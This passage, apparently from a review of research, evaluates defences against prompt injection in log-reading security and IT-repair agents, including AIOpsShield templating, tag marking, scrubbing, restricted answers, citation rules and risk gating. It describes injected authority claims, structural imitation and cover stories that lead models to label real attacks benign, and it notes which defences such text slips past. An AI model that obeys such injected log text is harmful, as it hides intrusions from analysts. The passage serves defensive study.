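Gazani and colleagues' second layer appears to do much better, with 18 detections, and a model that knows what to look for may well be a better detector. But their test was also easier, because all 20 texts gave the model an order or a new role, and none just offered an innocent explanation for an event. They also report no false-alarm rate.

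Even a low false-alarm rate matters when the volume of logs is high. In Canale's simulation, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4,200 records a day if it scanned everything, and up to 21 if it scanned only the events sent to the model. Even 21 is about twice the ten false alarms a day that Canale allowed for the whole detection system.

A correctly detected injection attempt gives analysts a good lead, since ordinary visitors rarely address a security model in their usernames. Gazani and colleagues therefore send each blocked attempt back to the SIEM as a high-severity alert that includes the attacker's address, rather than silently dropping the record.

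### Replacing outsiders' text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built for IT-repair agents, doesn't have to recognise an injection. It replaces everything an outsider could have written, in five steps:

1. A crawler lists the parts of an application that accept input. The defender adds any that it missed.
2. A testing tool sends requests to all of them, with a unique marker string in each input.
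3. AIOpsShield searches the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Wherever it appears, an outsider can write.
4. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed words from the variable parts and labels the part with the marker as untrusted.
5. When an agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each record against the templates and replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders.

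An invented example:

```
stored record:       message="User [text sent as a username] is not registered"
what the agent gets: message="User Username#12 is not registered"
```

The first four steps happen before the agent is deployed and use only the defender's own strings, so an attacker cannot influence the templates. A template could still be too narrow, for instance by allowing only letters in a username. To prevent this, AIOpsShield replaces the marker with five random strings containing all kinds of characters, and the template must match all five.

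The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can match records that share a username without reading the username. The original records stay in storage for people to inspect.

Setting up the defence produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel system. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, which had succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence, and none succeeded.

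However, the tool that mapped the inputs in step 2 also delivered the attacks, so the defence had already seen the entry points they used. The result shows that the templates worked on known inputs, but an attacker might still find an input that the tool missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is unlikely if setup is thorough, because defenders can read their own source code. That is reasonable for a company's own application but less so for a product it bought. Pasquini and colleagues also warn that some telemetry may have too little structure for a template, and they recommend checking the templates by hand.

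AIOpsShield had little effect on normal work. On the 12 repair tasks without an attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield, one fewer than without it. But this test could hardly have shown a loss in diagnosis, because the agent failed every diagnosis run even without the defence. The faults, a wrong network port and a missing database user, also did not depend on what visitors typed. A fault that occurs only when someone enters a certain date would be a harder test.

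### When the attacker's words are the evidence

AIOpsShield depends on user-supplied text being of little use to the agent. In security work, that text may be the only sign of an attack:

```
stored record:       path="/search?q=[attempt to break into the database]"  status=200
what the agent gets: path="Path#31"  status=200
```

After the replacement, the request looks like any other search. How much a triage agent would lose depends on the attack:

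| Attack | What the agent could still see | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | Number, timing and source of the attempts, and repeated usernames | Whether the names resemble those of real staff |
| Database attack in a web address | Source, time and the server's response | The attack itself |
| Phishing from a lookalike domain | That several people received mail from one domain | The resemblance |
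| Malicious command line | Which account ran something, where and when | What the command did |

Replacement therefore suits password guessing, where the pattern of events matters more than the words, and works badly for the other three. Setup would also be harder, because a SOC collects records from many vendors' products and attackers need a foothold to write to some fields, such as command lines. The mapping in the first three steps would still be useful by itself, because the SOC would learn which fields outsiders can write to.

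*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) opposes removing injected text. It says the agent's report should quote an injected string word for word, because suppressing evidence "is its own failure". It proposes shortening such text, neutralising special characters and putting the text in a marked region of the prompt. This keeps most of the evidence, but the agent can still read a cover story, which needs no special characters.

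As a compromise, ordinary code could examine the text and give the model only the result, such as "the path matches two rules for database attacks". The interface could show analysts the original text next to the model's answer. However, the model would receive only what the rules can recognise, so it would lose much of its advantage with unfamiliar attacks.

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes another way to keep most of the text away from the model. In its system, Sieve, the model reads a few sample lines and writes a program that extracts the answer from the full log. An attacker's text reaches the model only if it is in the sample. The program has no outbound network access, so it can't send data to an attacker. But a crafted line could still lead the model to write plausible code that returns wrong results, and the paper calls its precautions "defense-in-depth measures,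 not guarantees". Sieve suits questions such as how many logins failed overnight, but is less suitable for deciding whether a command line is malicious, because someone still has to read the command.

### Marking, scrubbing and restricted answers

If the model must read the log text, the application can present it more carefully. Pandey and Bhujang tested three defences of this kind on gpt-4o-mini.

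The first defence, called structured prompting, put each field between named tags and stated in the system prompt that field values were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspect phrases with "[FILTERED]". The third kept the tags and the system prompt statement but replaced the filter with a restriction on the model's answer, which had to take a fixed form, such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" for a label, or one of three prepared sentences for a recommendation.

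The table gives attack success rates for the two types of injected text that worked best, and the average over all four types:

| Task and injected text | No defence | Marking | Marking and scrubbing | Marking and restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, structural imitation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
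| Summary, structural imitation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, structural imitation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all four types and three tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Each rate except the average comes from 120 malicious logs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Scrubbing and restricted answers were about equally good against the text that a capable attacker would choose. Over the six combinations in the table, the averages are 50.5% without a defence, 33.2% with marking, 22.5% with scrubbing and 23.5% with restricted answers. Restricted answers look best in the overall averages, but half of the combinations in those averages involve direct overrides or encoded text, which rarely worked even without a defence.

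Marking greatly reduced the effect of authority claims on labels and recommendations but did little against structural imitation, which copies the marking itself. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping field contents, which means rewriting special characters so that the text can't contain a working tag. A model might still respond to text that roughly resembles a tag.

Scrubbing was the best defence against structural imitation in summaries and recommendations. But it raised the success rate of direct overrides in summaries to 15%, from 5% with marking. Pandey and Bhujang don't explain this. Perhaps the obvious command had helped the model detect the attack, and scrubbing removed it.

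Marking adds only a few words to the prompt, while a list of suspect phrases needs regular updates. Analysts lose the most when the answer is restricted, because they no longer get the free-text summary that may have been their reason for using a language model. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless logs in each condition to guard against defences that label everything malicious, but they give no error rates for those logs, so the number of false alarms each defence would add is unclear.

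### Why restricted answers let more authority claims through

With marking alone, authority claims got 15% of malicious logs (18) labelled benign. Adding restricted answers raised this to 33% (40 logs), a difference too large to attribute to chance. The rate for recommendations also rose, from 11% to 20%.

Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the output can't stop the model from reading the claim. That explains why the restriction might not help, but not why it would do harm, because the model also read the claim when marking was the only defence. They also suggest that when the model has only "a binary choice", its deference to authority leads it to label more cases benign. This could explain the increase if the choice were binary, but their method lists three permitted labels, so the model could have answered "suspicious" in uncertain cases.

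The way software turned answers into labels may have contributed. Pandey and Bhujang say the restriction is applied after the model answers. Suppose the model wrote that a request looked like an attack but might be an approved test. With marking alone, this answer might not count as benign, but software that had to pick a permitted label might choose "benign". If such answers counted as downgraded labels, there can't have been many, because downgrades stayed below 8% in every labelling condition.

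The published rates aren't enough to answer the question. Comparing the model's original answers with the final labels would show whether the conversion was responsible. Adding a fourth label, "needs human review", would show whether the model lacked a way to express doubt.

Fixed formats don't always have this effect, since attacks in Nakajima's tests worked least often when the analyst asked for a structured answer. A SOC that restricts its agent's answers should therefore test the exact format it plans to use.

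### Tying conclusions to cited fields

Manivannan and Alharthi's agent investigates activity in a decoy, a storage area in Amazon's cloud that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. They require every factual claim in its report to follow from something the agent observed. If $R$ is the report and $P$ is the collected evidence, then

$$\text{for every } c \in \mathrm{claims}(R) \text{ there is a } p \in P \text{ that entails } c$$

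One defence tries to stop the model from making things up by limiting the prompt to evidence the agent collected. If a field is missing, the prompt leaves it out, because the model might invent a value for an empty field.

In ten simulated intrusions, the researchers found no unsupported claims in the agent's reports, and nine reports reconstructed the events completely. The researchers scored the reports themselves and did not compare the design with an ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to these results.

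They also did not test it against injected text, and their prototype lacks most of the protections they recommend for it. The rule is meant to stop a model from inventing facts, but an attacker puts false statements into the evidence. For example, the false address in the first SpiderLabs summary appeared in the record's user agent. A check that looked for the address anywhere in the evidence would have accepted it, but one that required it to come from the source field would have rejected it.

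A useful rule has to account for who wrote each field. Manivannan and Alharthi separate what the cloud provider determines, such as the time, source address, account and action, from what the client supplies, such as file names and user agents. Their prototype groups events using only the provider's fields, so attackers can't change the grouping with text they write. A SOC could extend this by accepting a "benign" verdict only if it rests on fields that outsiders can't write.

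Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that the model cite the fields behind any benign judgement and advise inaction only if software can check the evidence. If a record mentioned an approved test, for instance, software could look for it in the security team's own schedule. They did not evaluate this approach. It would probably leave more alerts open, because the only explanation for many harmless events is text that an employee wrote.

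Canale's results show that citations aren't enough by themselves. The models had to list the events they relied on, and they never cited one that wasn't in the evidence. For real attacks, 56–68% of the cited events belonged to the attack, but the models still closed some of those alerts despite citing the right records.

### Limits on what an answer can do

Canale also tested a rule that lets the model close an alert only when its confidence is at least 0.9 and a risk score is below 0.9. Ordinary code calculates the risk score from the detection signals. Before any injection, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had closed every alert for 17 attacks. The rule kept at least one alert open for six of them, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. It also reduced the success rate of an attacker with eight attempts from 56% to 30%. For Gemini 4, the success rate of an attacker with up to four attempts fell from 17%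 to 8%.

The confidence requirement is the weaker part of the rule because the model supplies the confidence value, whereas the risk score doesn't depend on what the model writes. The small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 every time, so the requirement had no effect for them.

Canale's complete system also sent alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. This rule and a separate fast route for rare, severe signals sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 still cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and removed none of the other 25 attacks from the analysts' queue. In three further simulations, however, the model's verdicts removed four attacks from the queue.

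For agents that run commands, Shah recommends approving read-only commands automatically, asking a person before any change, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. Shah expects this to stop most of LogJack's attacks even if no filter detects them, but did not test it.

Output checks work better for commands than for verdicts, because software can recognise many dangerous commands but "benign" is always a valid label. Gazani and colleagues' check, for example, accepts four actions: blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process and doing nothing. If an attacker gets the model to choose "nothing" during a real attack, that output may pass the check.

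### Layered defences

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a more defensive prompt and output validation. On LogInject, this reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%, which implies a starting rate of about 87.5%. The 8.4% may describe the most vulnerable model, because 87.5% is closer to the highest rate they report without defences (88.2%) than to the average (83.4%).

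This is a large improvement, but an attacker can send more than one record. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.084)^{10} \approx 58\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again. One success may be enough to plant a false lead, but an attacker who wants to hide an intrusion has to mislead the model about most of the evidence, and every extra attempt leaves another record.

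Layers add the most protection when they fail on different texts. Three layers that each let through 40% of attacks would together let through 6.4% if their failures were unrelated. But a cover story could get past all three for related reasons. It contains no command for the filter to find, the prompt tells the model to treat it as data, and the resulting label is valid, so it passes the output check. LogInject's overall figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 8.4% comes from cover stories.

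### Attackers who adapt

Pandey and Bhujang, Shah, Karanjai and colleagues, and Gazani and colleagues all used fixed sets of injected text. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they can overstate protection, because a real attacker can change a text that fails. Shah cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight defences and got past all of them with adaptive attacks.

The adaptive attacker's first attempts worked far more often than Canale's fixed strings, even though the attacker had not yet seen any verdict for that case. Tailoring the text to the event was apparently enough to make a large difference, and an outsider who can't see the agent's answers can do that too. Tests with the fixed strings alone would have suggested that telling the model to treat fields as data was a nearly sufficient defence.

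Defences that don't depend on wording should work better against rewritten text. AIOpsShield replaces a field regardless of its contents, and Canale's risk rule sends an alert to an analyst regardless of the model's assessment. But attackers can also change the attack itself. Canale's complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of other types. An intruder using an unfamiliar technique may not need to mislead the model, because the model receives no alert.

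A stronger test would give the attacker a description of the defence and a fixed number of attempts, then report success after each one. It should also confirm that the injected text reached the model, since Emerging Evaluations Project found conditions in which the success rate was zero solely because the text was not retrieved. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separately measuring whether the injected text appears in the report (as it should), whether the model acts on it, and whether the agent makes an unintended tool call. This would prevent a defence from getting credit for hiding evidence.
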